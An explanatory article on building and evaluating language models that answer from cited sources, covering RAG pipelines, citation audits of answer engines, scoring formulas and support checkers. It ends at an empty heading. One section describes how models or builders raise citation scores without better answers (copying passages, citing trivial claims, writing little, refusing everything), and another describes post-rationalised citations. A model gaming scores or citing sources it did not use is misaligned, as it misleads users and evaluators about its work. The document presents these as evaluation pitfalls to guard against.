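# Language models that answer from cited evidence: how to build and test faithful, robust specialists

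## What evidence-based question answering is and how it fails

Evidence-based question answering is the task of answering a question using only supplied sources, with each sentence of the answer citing the source that supports it. The main component of such a system is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Search engines now show such answers above their lists of links, and developers have built narrower versions for fields such as climate science, law and medicine.

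A language model on its own doesn't show where its claims come from, and it sometimes hallucinates, producing false claims as fluently as true ones. If an answer is based on documents that readers can open, they can check it. But citations are often less reliable than readers assume, which limits how much this helps.

### From documents to a cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The builder splits the documents into passages in advance, because a whole report is too long and covers too many topics to match against one question. When a user asks a question, a retriever, which can be an ordinary search engine, selects the few passages that seem to fit best. The system combines the question, the passages and some instructions into a prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes its answer from that prompt. Either the model adds citations as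 it writes, or another component adds them to the finished text. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence in commercial answer engines and in "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

Errors at an early step are hard to detect at a later one. If splitting a document separates a number from the sentence that qualifies it, the model may quote the number correctly and still mislead the reader. The retriever may also miss the one passage that matters, and nothing in the prompt will show that it is missing.

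The answer can draw on the model's parametric knowledge as well as the prompt. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a source in front of it. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. This knowledge can't be switched off. An instruction to use only the passages is just more text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it.

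A builder who wants better compliance can rearrange the other parts of the system or train the model further. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, in this case questions with passages and well-cited answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely, so no example answers are needed.

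### A constructed example

The question and the five passages below are constructed for illustration and come from no study. The question is: *Why does the global sea level rise as the climate warms?*

| Passage | Text | Helps to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Seawater expands as it warms, so a warmer ocean takes up more room. | Yes |
| B | Glaciers and ice sheets on land lose ice as the climate warms, and the meltwater runs into the sea. | Yes |
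| C | The pull of the Moon and the Sun raises and lowers the sea along most coasts twice a day. | No |
| D | Arctic sea ice floats on the ocean and reaches its smallest extent each September. | No |
| E | Wheat yields fall when a heatwave strikes while the crop is in flower. | No |

A good answer needs two sentences: "Seawater expands as it warms (A). Meltwater from ice on land adds to the ocean (B)." Passages C, D and E are distractors, which are passages in the prompt that do not help to answer the question. E is easy to ignore. D is much riskier because it mentions ice and the ocean, and a model could well write "Melting sea ice also raises the sea level (D)". That sentence looks as well sourced as the others, but passage D doesn't mention sea level. Floating ice also already displaces roughly its own weight of water, so its melting hardly raises the sea.

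### The task in formal terms

Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, give the task an exact form. The model receives a question q together with a set of relevant sources S_rel and a set of irrelevant sources S_irr. A template P arranges all of it into a prompt, and the model M returns pairs:

Answer = M(P(q, S_rel ∪ S_irr)) = {(a₁, s₁), (a₂, s₂), …, (aₙ, sₙ)}

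Each aᵢ is a sentence, and each sᵢ is the source it cites. In the constructed example, S_rel contains A and B, and S_irr contains C, D and E. The model receives the two sets combined, without labels, so it also has to work out which sources are relevant.

The content of every aᵢ must come from sᵢ and not from parametric knowledge. Each sᵢ must entail its aᵢ, which means that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. Passage A entails "Warm seawater takes up more room than cold" but not "Expansion is the main cause of the rise", even if that is true. The model may answer without a citation only when S_rel is empty, and its answer must then be that the sources do not address the question, which is called abstention.

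The template of Schimanski and colleagues also forbids more than one source per sentence, partly because their automatic checkers were trained on single claims, each paired with a single piece of evidence. This rule excludes some good sentences, such as "The sea rises because water expands and land ice melts", which passages A and B support together. A builder can reasonably relax the rule, but then needs a checker that can check a sentence against two sources at once.

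Schimanski and colleagues use "specialist" in their title to mean a model tuned for evidence-based answering, rather than an untuned generalist. They worried that tuning might leave a model unable to handle questions and sources unlike its training examples, but in their tests, training on synthetic data raised scores on unfamiliar material as well. In everyday use, "specialist" more often means a system built for one professional field. ClimateQA, a tool that answers from the reports of the intergovernmental panels on climate and biodiversity, is an example, and Schimanski and colleagues took one of their test sets from it. A system can be a specialist in one sense but not the other, since a legal research product can run on an untuned general model and a model tuned to cite well may have no particular strength in law.

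### Three questions inside the word "faithful"

When people praise a cited answer as faithful, they may mean that it is true, that the cited source supports it, or that the source influenced the model in writing it.

A model that accurately repeats a mistaken passage produces a statement that is supported but false. Truth and support are easy to confuse because a good source usually provides both. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) note in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that they measured whether a reader could check a statement, not whether it was true. Source quality is also separate from support. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports AI-generated pages among the sources that four popular engines cited on politics, health and the environment. A support check will pass an accurate summary of such a page whether the page is right or wrong.

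Models can also reach the same conclusion with citations of very different quality, so a reader cannot judge the citations from the conclusion alone. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes ten models that all gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation matched its source. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100% of those citations did not match their sources.

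Influence is the least familiar of the three. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain it with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. If the model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites it, the source both supports the answer and produced it. If the model instead produces "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, then looks for a document that agrees and cites document 1, the output is identical and the citation is still correct, but document 1 did not produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, meaning that the model answers first and then cites a passage that seems to fit. It is sometimes detectable, as when the model cites document 2 merely because the word "Berlin" occurs there.

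Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Causal citation faithfulness is a good name for this, since many writers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone. Checking the causal condition takes an experiment or, as van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, an examination of the model's internal workings. Wallat and colleagues estimate that up to 57% of citations in their test were post-rationalised.

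A citation serves the reader as long as the cited page supports the sentence. The builder also needs to know whether the model used the page or answered from memory, because collections change. If next year's edition of a guideline reverses a recommendation, a model that answers from the guideline will reverse its answer, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old advice and cite the new edition for it. A test on the earlier collection would not have shown this difference.

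### Why retrieval alone did not solve the problem

Liu and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model given the right pages would use them. They studied four commercial engines that cited web pages in their answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023 they collected responses to 1,450 queries, which ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance examination of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat lowered the first average considerably, with 11.1%, but the other three engines still averaged a poor 65%. The same annotators rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

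Liu and colleagues suspect that how well citations support an answer depends largely on whether the retrieved pages answer the question. Citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences when the query had a short answer in Wikipedia, but only 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which no single web page answers. Without a suitable page, the engine would still write an answer and fill it with statements that its citations don't support. This explanation is likely but untested, because they did not vary the retrieval. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of queries, while the other three engines gave no answer to fewer than 0.5%.

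An answer with a high support rate could also be useless. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, with accurate citations, and didn't answer the question. Across the four engines, citation accuracy and perceived helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96. Four engines are very few for a correlation, but the relationship is plausible because copied text is nearly always supported and often irrelevant to the question.

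Later audits found the same weakness in newer products. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports fabricated links and citations to copied versions of articles. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 40 to 68% of citations from three answer engines were accurate, and that the engines often cited an irrelevant page when another page they had listed supported the sentence. For deep research agents, the share of relevant statements not supported by any listed source ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's agent to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These percentages warrant some caution because a language model, by default GPT-5, did the checking, and its verdicts on a sample of 100 correlated with human ones at only 0.62.

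The newest audit of comparable breadth is by Seo and colleagues, from May 2026. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities (expert forums on subjects from medicine to programming) to ten models from five providers. They then downloaded the cited pages where they could and had a language model score 761,495 citations for how well the sentence reflected the page. The scoring model agreed closely with human annotators on 200 samples for each kind of judgement. It scored 30.6% of citations as misrepresenting their source, and the rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most cited sentences were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it.

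In 2026, 69.4% of citations passed, compared with 74.5% in 2023. The best model reached 87.7%, compared with 89.5% for Bing Chat in the earlier audit. This doesn't prove a decline, because the 2026 audit used harder questions, a machine judge and a different pass mark. One of its ten models, GPT-5, is also no longer OpenAI's newest. Still, the share of citations that pass has not visibly improved in three years, although models have become much stronger. Seo and colleagues did not count sentences that lack a citation, so their audit has no figure to compare with the earlier 51.5%.

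They also measured the quality of the sources. GPT-5 chose sources of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog for a medical question, in only 8.0% of its citations, but misrepresented the page in 42.3% of them. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of misrepresentation, 12.3%, but drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable sources. Finding a good page and using it properly are evidently separate abilities. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, likewise found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent in the summaries Google shows above its search results.

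Their headline figure is far more favourable. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 separate claims in Google's summaries from March and April 2026. The pages did not mention most of these unsupported claims, but cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. For example, one summary said the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon, while the sources described a loop around it. The pipeline could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

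Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims in Google's summaries on health questions were consistent with the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an October audit of 3,474 of Google's summaries on medical questions, found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. Support is unlikely to have fallen that far within six months, and the two studies measured it differently. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches, and accepted support from any page the summary cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* checked each statement only against the citations attached to it, and used a different automatic checker.

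## Scoring a cited answer

The two audits of Google's health summaries reached very different results, partly because they counted support differently. Before comparing two scores, it helps to know exactly what each one counts.

### The human standard

Most automatic scores approximate a judgement that people can make by reading. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines that judgement and names it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to P, s". The paper leaves the trustworthiness of the source to a separate measure.

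Annotators must be able to understand a sentence before they can apply the test. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Annotators judge this fuller meaning, which linguists call the explicature. The date of the statement also matters, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only became true 15 years after his death.

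Five annotators rate each answer in two steps. They first read the answer without the source and decide whether all of it is understandable. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because readers tend to forgive a vague sentence when the source fills in what is missing. The annotators then see the source and decide whether it fully supports everything in the answer. A single span with misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail fails the whole answer. The majority rating is final.

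Trained annotators agree fairly well on the second step, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the remaining disagreement comes from background knowledge. For example, a source that lists the running times of three films supports the sentence that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy. This will come up very often in law or medicine, so a builder should write down what knowledge the annotators may assume.

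An AIS score also depends on which answers are counted. Rashkin and colleagues report it as a share of the understandable answers. One small untuned model scored 82.6% on a set of conversational questions, but only 43.0% of its answers were understandable, so about 36% of all its answers were both understandable and attributable.

Human rating is slow and expensive. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an automatic version, AutoAIS, which replaces the annotator with a model trained on natural language inference (deciding whether one text entails another). A model in this role is a support checker, and its mistakes carry over into every score in the rest of this section that depends on support.

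### Source quality and attributability

Schimanski and colleagues split the judgement into two scores. Source quality concerns only which sources an answer cites. With S_cite for the set of cited sources, and S_rel and S_irr for the relevant and irrelevant sources in the prompt:

Source quality = 1 if S_cite is not empty and contains nothing from S_irr

Source quality = 1 if S_cite and S_rel are both empty

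Source quality = 0 in every other case

The score is pass-or-fail for the whole answer, and calculating it requires knowing which sources are relevant. Schimanski and colleagues know this for their synthetic questions because they wrote the relevant passages for each one and took the irrelevant ones from other topics. They don't calculate the score for their two tests built from real retrieval systems, where nearly every retrieved passage was at least somewhat relevant to the question.

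Attributability concerns the sentences:

Attributability = |A_en| / |A| = 1 − (|A_un| + |A_format|) / |A|

Here |A| is the number of sentences in the answer. A_en is the set of sentences entailed by their cited source, A_un is the set of those not entailed, and A_format is the set of those with a missing or malformed citation. A sentence counts as entailed only if two support checkers agree that it is, because Schimanski and colleagues consider wrongly accepting a sentence more harmful than wrongly rejecting one.

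The two scores can move in opposite directions. On the synthetic science questions, GPT-4 scored 62.7% for source quality and 86.3% for attributability. On questions that people had put to search engines, it scored 99.1% and 60.3%. Schimanski and colleagues say source quality was high on the second set because its topics vary, which makes an irrelevant source easy to recognise. Recognising the right source evidently didn't help GPT-4 much in representing it accurately.

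The two formulas also miss one kind of bad answer. Attributability applies only to answers with at least one citation, because a model should cite nothing when no source is relevant. If S_rel is empty and the model answers from parametric knowledge without citing anything, it violates the instructions, but the answer still passes because source quality is 1 and attributability doesn't apply. A builder who uses these scores needs a separate check that an uncited answer is an abstention.

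### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pair of scores that much later work uses. Its benchmark, ALCE, has three sets of 1,000 questions and lets a model cite up to three passages for each sentence. The function φ(x, s) equals 1 if the support checker decides that text x entails sentence s, and 0 otherwise. C is the set of passages that a sentence cites.

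Citation recall of a sentence = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision of a citation c = 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation c counts as irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that the cited passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations together do. Recall is an average over sentences, and precision is an average over citations.

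Under this definition, a redundant citation does not lower the score as long as its passage supports the sentence on its own. Gao and colleagues chose this because people often add a second source to make a claim more credible, and readers may welcome that in medical advice, for example.

The definition can go wrong when several passages each support part of a sentence. For example, the sentence "The sea rises because water expands and land ice melts" might cite one passage on expansion and one on land ice. Both are needed to support the full sentence, so both count as precise. But if the answer also cites a third passage that repeats the first in other words, either passage on expansion can be removed without losing support. Both then count as irrelevant and precision falls to 1/3, although every citation supports part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In their comparison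 with human judgments, annotators accepted about a third of the citations that the automatic checker had flagged as irrelevant.

A precision score is close to meaningless unless the definition of precision is stated, because the choice of definition can change the score greatly. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports precision for one GPT-3.5 set-up as 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under a revised one.

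### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers the earlier question about rising sea levels, for which only passages A (seawater expands) and B (meltwater from ice on land) are relevant. The model writes:

1. Seawater expands as it warms (A).
2. A warmer ocean takes up more room (A).
3. Meltwater from glaciers and ice sheets runs into the sea (B).
4. Expansion is the main cause of the rise (A).
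5. The sea will go on rising for centuries.

The passages support the first three sentences. Sentence 4 overstates passage A, which doesn't compare causes, and sentence 5 has no citation. Attributability and citation recall are therefore both 3/5. Three of the four citations belong to supported sentences, so citation precision is 3/4. Sentence 5 lowers recall but not precision, because it has no citation to count. Source quality is 1, since A and B are both relevant and the score ignores the wording of the sentences.

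Now the model adds passage D, the distractor about floating sea ice, to sentence 3, which then ends "(B, D)". Nothing else changes.

| Score | Original answer | With D added to sentence 3 | Sentence 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attributability, one citation per sentence | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/1 |
| Citation recall | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/1 |
| Citation precision | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/1 |
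| Causes of the rise covered | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Recall doesn't change because B and D together still entail sentence 3. Precision falls because two of the now five citations fail: D is irrelevant, and the citation in sentence 4 was already failing. Attributability falls if a double citation counts as a format error, as the rule against citing several sources in one sentence implies. The answer fails on source quality because a single irrelevant citation fails the whole answer.

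A stray citation does the reader little harm, since the answer contains the same information and there is just one more useless passage to open. Precision describes that harm best. The all-or-nothing source quality score is useful for removing flawed examples from a training set, which is one of the ways Schimanski and colleagues use it. But it's too blunt to compare two finished systems well, because an answer with one stray citation and an answer with ten both get 0.

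### Combining scores into one number

The usual single score for citations is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). It is low if either part is low, but quite different systems can have the same F1. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test on ALCE in which Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with its own citations and reached a recall of 61.4, a precision of 58.1 and an F1 of 59.7. The developers then removed the citations and had a much smaller model, Granite 3.2 8B with an add-on trained for citing, supply new ones for the same text. Recall fell to 54.8, precision rose to 65.9, and F1 was 59.8. Despite the nearly equal F1 scores, a law firm that wants every sentence covered should choose the first system, and a newsroom that wants no useless links should choose the second.

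Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, go further and combine citations, correctness and abstention:

TRUST = ⅓ (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC)

F1_GC is the F1 of citation precision and recall, and is similar to ALCE's citation metrics. F1_GR measures whether the model answers when the passages contain an answer and refuses when they don't. F1_AC measures correctness and is the most original of the three.

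Earlier tests compared an answer with a list of expected "gold" claims, regardless of where the model got them. This favours a model that ignores its passages. In Gao and colleagues' tests on everyday "why" and "how" questions, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected claims without passages, but 12.0% when it answered from five retrieved passages. When the researchers added citations to the answers written without passages, citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for the answers written from passages.

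Song and colleagues count only the gold claims that the passages contain. Let A_G be the gold claims, A_D the claims obtainable from the documents, and A_R the claims in the response. Correctness for one question is then

|A_R ∩ A_G ∩ A_D| / |A_G ∩ A_D|

If a question has four gold claims and the passages contain two of them, the older rule lets a model that sticks to its passages score at most 2/4, while one that answers from memory can score 4/4. Under the new rule, both can score at most 2/2. To calculate F1_AC, Song and colleagues add up the scores for all the answerable questions that the model answered. Dividing this sum by the number of answered questions gives the precision, dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives the recall, and F1_AC combines the two.

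This removes the bonus for claims found nowhere in the passages, but a post-rationalised answer can still get full credit.

Averaging three parts also hides failures in any one of them. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses TRUST to compare methods, but it also reports the parts. On one dataset, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model prompted with a couple of examples, has a TRUST score of 22.8 but a citation score of 0.34 out of 100. Nearly all of the 22.8 comes from correctness and refusals, so the total alone doesn't show that the citations are worthless.

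### Raising a score without improving the answer

A builder who optimizes for a score long enough will usually find a way to raise it that readers wouldn't notice or wouldn't want. The easiest way is to fix the format. Suppose a model cites five of its ten sentences and four of those are supported, so attributability is 4/10. After training, it cites all ten and eight are supported. Attributability has doubled, but the share of cited sentences that are supported is still 80%. The extra citations help readers, but the model has become no better at representing what its sources contain.

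Schimanski and colleagues worried that their results might have come about this way. They recalculated attributability using only the sentences with correctly formatted citations, and fine-tuning still raised it in every setting, so both format and support had improved. The recalculation also reversed a ranking. On questions about companies' sustainability reports, GPT-4 had led GPT-3.5 by 61.2% to 46.7%, but GPT-3.5 was ahead once format errors were left out. This check takes almost no extra work once the sentences have been scored, and anyone who reports a score that mixes format with support should also report the recalculated score.

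Copying works even better than formatting. Gao and colleagues tried two deliberately lazy systems on questions with several short factual answers:

| System | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Copy the top passage whole | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Copy its first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

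Both lazy systems have almost perfect citations. The one that copied the whole passage could barely be detected from its correctness score, but it could be detected from its fluency score, an automatic comparison with human answers. The two-sentence version could not be detected from fluency, but its correctness fell by more than half. So an evaluation needs at least two other measures besides the citation scores.

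Rashkin and colleagues found the same pattern with human raters. On news summaries, a program that only extracts sentences from the article scored 99.4% on AIS, and a program that writes its own sentences scored 87.2%. The highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article scored only 54.1%, though most editors would rank the three differently.

A model can also raise its score by citing claims that the question didn't ask for. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations on the word "novel", three on the title, which the question had already supplied, and none on "three months". The average score for these citations could be perfect even though the one fact the question asked for has no citation. Scores per sentence have the same weakness. If the model in the worked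 example had added five trivial sentences copied from its passages, attributability would have risen from 3/5 to 8/10 without either faulty sentence being fixed. A good remedy is to mark in advance which claims the question asks for and report how many of them have a supporting citation.

A model can also raise its scores by writing very little. The last column of the table for the worked example gives the scores for an answer that contains only "Seawater expands as it warms (A)". All four are perfect, but half of the explanation is missing. If the model had deleted only sentences 4 and 5, its scores would also have been perfect, and the answer would have been better. The citation scores are the same for both answers, but a count of the expected claims would show that the first is incomplete.

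At the extreme, a model can refuse every question. One method in Yan and colleagues' comparison scored 0 for both correctness and citations on a set of expert questions, but 40.66 for refusals, which gave it a TRUST score of 13.55. A model that refused every question in that set would score almost the same, because 1,487 of the 2,169 questions have no answer in the passages.

Milder versions of this are harder to spot. When Schimanski and colleagues trained Llama-2 on their most strictly filtered examples, its answers to climate questions averaged 4.15 sentences, compared with 5.34 after training on the unfiltered set. They argue that a shorter answer is not necessarily less helpful, which is true of their example, a question about the top-ranked woman in tennis that needs only a name. They also consider that source quality and attributability already cover helpfulness well enough, but this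 is too generous, because a single sentence about seawater passes both. They concede elsewhere that their work doesn't fully assess helpfulness.

Length is easy to report and should appear next to any gain in attributability. Completeness is harder to measure because it requires a list of what a good answer would contain. Gao and colleagues had a language model extract three claims from each reference answer, and found that 112 of 120 claims were relevant and faithful to the answer. They acknowledge that three claims from one answer can't cover every good reply to an open question.

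Finally, a builder can use the score to choose among answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In the sample they gave to annotators, automatic recall on the factual questions rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall as judged by humans rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. On the "why" and "how" questions the gains were closer, at 10.2 points by the automatic measure and 8.9 by human judgement. Selection did improve the answers in both cases, but part of the automatic gain came from picking answers that the checker overrated. Answers chosen with the help of a checker should therefore be graded by a different evaluator.

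### Scoring whole answers without citations

Some tests don't require citations and check only whether a document supports the answer. One example is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, first released in December 2024. The model receives a long document and a request, such as a question or a request for a summary, and is told to use only the document. Several language models from different companies then judge the response. They first decide whether it addresses the request, and disqualify it if it evades the request, even if it is accurate. For the remaining responses, they decide whether the document fully supports what the response says. The final score averages the judges' verdicts.

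The first stage prevents a response from earning a point with a vague sentence or two that no one could fault. It won't catch everything, since a response can address a request and still leave out something important.

In this kind of test, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the results can't be compared with per-sentence scores. If a model supports each sentence 90% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 59% of its five-sentence answers will have no errors. A whole-answer score also doesn't measure whether readers could find the evidence, which is much of the work of checking an answer against a long document.

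### Usefulness to the person who asked

None of these scores measures whether an answer helped anyone. Gao and colleagues asked paid annotators to rate how helpful and informative each response was, from 1 to 5. On the "why" and "how" questions, the three systems they tested all averaged between 3.5 and 3.6, but the annotators judged that citations fully supported 13.4% of sentences from the worst system and 59.7% from the best. People apparently rate a fluent, relevant answer as helpful whether or not its citations support it.

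Usefulness is therefore a poor substitute for a support score, but it is still worth measuring. The annotators hadn't asked the questions and had no stake in the answers. For a specialised system, a better judge is a practitioner with a real question, who can be asked what they would do next based on the answer and whether it left out anything they needed.

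## Choosing and validating an automatic support checker

Attributability, citation recall and citation precision are only as reliable as the support checker used to measure them. Builders can choose among several kinds of checker, but one that works well on some questions and sources may do little better than chance on others.

### How the checkers work

Most checkers take a sentence and a passage and return a number. The sentence passes if the number is above a chosen threshold.

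The simplest checkers count shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For the passage "Seawater expands as it warms", the false sentence "Seawater contracts as it warms" scores 0.67 because the two share four of their six distinct words, while the paraphrase "Oceans swell when heated" scores 0 because it shares none.

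An embedding model handles paraphrases better. It converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the checker measures how close the two lists are. But similar texts don't necessarily support each other, and the sentence about contracting seawater would probably still score high. BERTScore applies the same idea to single words, pairing each word in one text with the closest word in the other and averaging the similarities.

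Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled for whether one follows from the other. Two widely used training sets are MNLI, which covers many kinds of prose, and FEVER, which pairs factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Such a model can learn that "contracts" contradicts "expands", but its training pairs are usually simpler than the pair formed by a language model's sentence and the page it cites.

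AttrScore and MiniCheck are entailment models for that harder case. Yue and colleagues released AttrScore in 2023, and Schimanski and colleagues used its two best versions for their attributability score. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a summary of an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines say that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagreed only about labour and accepted the point about weather. A checker has to test each part of the sentence to detect this error.

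To create training examples of this kind, Tang and colleagues split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. It then writes one document that contains all of these sentences and another that leaves one out and so no longer supports the claim. MiniCheck is therefore trained on the same claim with two very similar documents and opposite labels. A second method starts from documents written by people and removes one sentence at a time. *MiniCheck* reports that the best version of the model, with only 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on ten human-labelled datasets at a 400th of the cost.

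MiniCheck checks each sentence on its own against one document at a time. A sentence such as "he was 25 years old" may therefore need rewriting before the check. If a builder allows several sources per sentence, those sources have to be joined into one text.

The last option is to prompt a general language model to judge support. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence and its cited passage and asked for one of three verdicts: full, partial or no support. In the prompt, they suggested putting "according to the citation" before the sentence and checking whether the result is accurate, which is close to the human AIS test. A prompted judge needs no training, but each verdict costs far more than one from a small model.

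### The same checkers on different datasets

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (June 2026) tested whether a builder can pick one checker and use it everywhere. They compared eight checkers: word overlap, two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet), a blend of word overlap and embeddings, BERTScore, two entailment models (one trained on MNLI, the other on FEVER), and MiniCheck.

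The term "attribution" often covers three different tasks: finding the passage that a sentence came from, deciding whether cited evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer, and checking a short factual claim. A checker can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. In a test of finding the right passage among distractors with many of the same words, MPNet ranked a correct passage first for 93.4% of sentences, compared with 77.5% for word overlap and 58.5% for an entailment model tested on a smaller sample. On VitaminC, a set of 4,000 short claims, the order was reversed, and all three entailment-trained models clearly beat the other five.

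Ding and colleagues' main results concern generated answers. They used 1,610 human judgments from AttributionBench, a collection that Li and colleagues published in 2024 by combining four datasets, and 2,150 from a separate dataset, HAGRID. The table gives each checker's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

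| Checker | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| MPNet embeddings | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 | 0.609 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 | 0.628 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 | 0.596 |
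| Entailment, MNLI | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| Entailment, FEVER | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 | 0.894 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 | 0.810 |

The MNLI model is the best of the eight checkers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but is close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers and long evidence. BERTScore shows the reverse pattern. Of the 28 pairs of checkers, 23 change order between these two datasets. No checker passed the test for transfer, which was to stay within the statistical margin of the best checker on all four AttributionBench datasets.

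Regret is the AUROC of the best checker on a dataset minus the AUROC of the chosen one. The MNLI model has a regret of 0 on AttributedQA but 0.378 on LFQA. MiniCheck isn't the best checker on any of the four datasets, but it has the lowest mean regret, 0.044, so it is a sensible default for someone with no labelled data.

But a builder would only know MiniCheck's average after testing it on all four datasets. Ding and colleagues also simulated a builder who has results from three datasets and picks the checker with the best average for use on the fourth. The mean regret was 0.172, worse than using the MNLI model everywhere, so good results on other people's data can evidently lead to a bad choice. When AttributedQA was the unseen dataset, for example, this rule chose BERTScore, which reaches only 0.692 there.

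Ding and colleagues attribute the poor LFQA result to one checkpoint (a particular trained version of a model), the MNLI model, rather than to entailment models in general. On the same LFQA sentences, two other entailment models, the FEVER model and MiniCheck, reached 0.720 and 0.852. Long answers alone don't explain the MNLI model's failure either, because it was the best of the eight models on HAGRID, where answers are also long but the evidence consists of short quotations.

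The cause remains unknown, though long evidence is a more plausible explanation. The average evidence in LFQA has 321 words in 14 sentences, compared with 103 words in four sentences for AttributedQA. But doubling the MNLI model's input limit didn't help, and with evidence of similar length it still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. A builder therefore can't predict from passage length whether a checker will work.

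ExpertQA, whose questions experts wrote, is the dataset most like specialist work, so its results matter to anyone building for a profession. None of the eight checkers scores above 0.62 on it, and three others that Ding and colleagues tried did no better. A checker this weak could not reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Ding and colleagues call the dataset underspecified and draw no conclusion from it, so the labels may be partly to blame for the low scores.

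### Language models as judges

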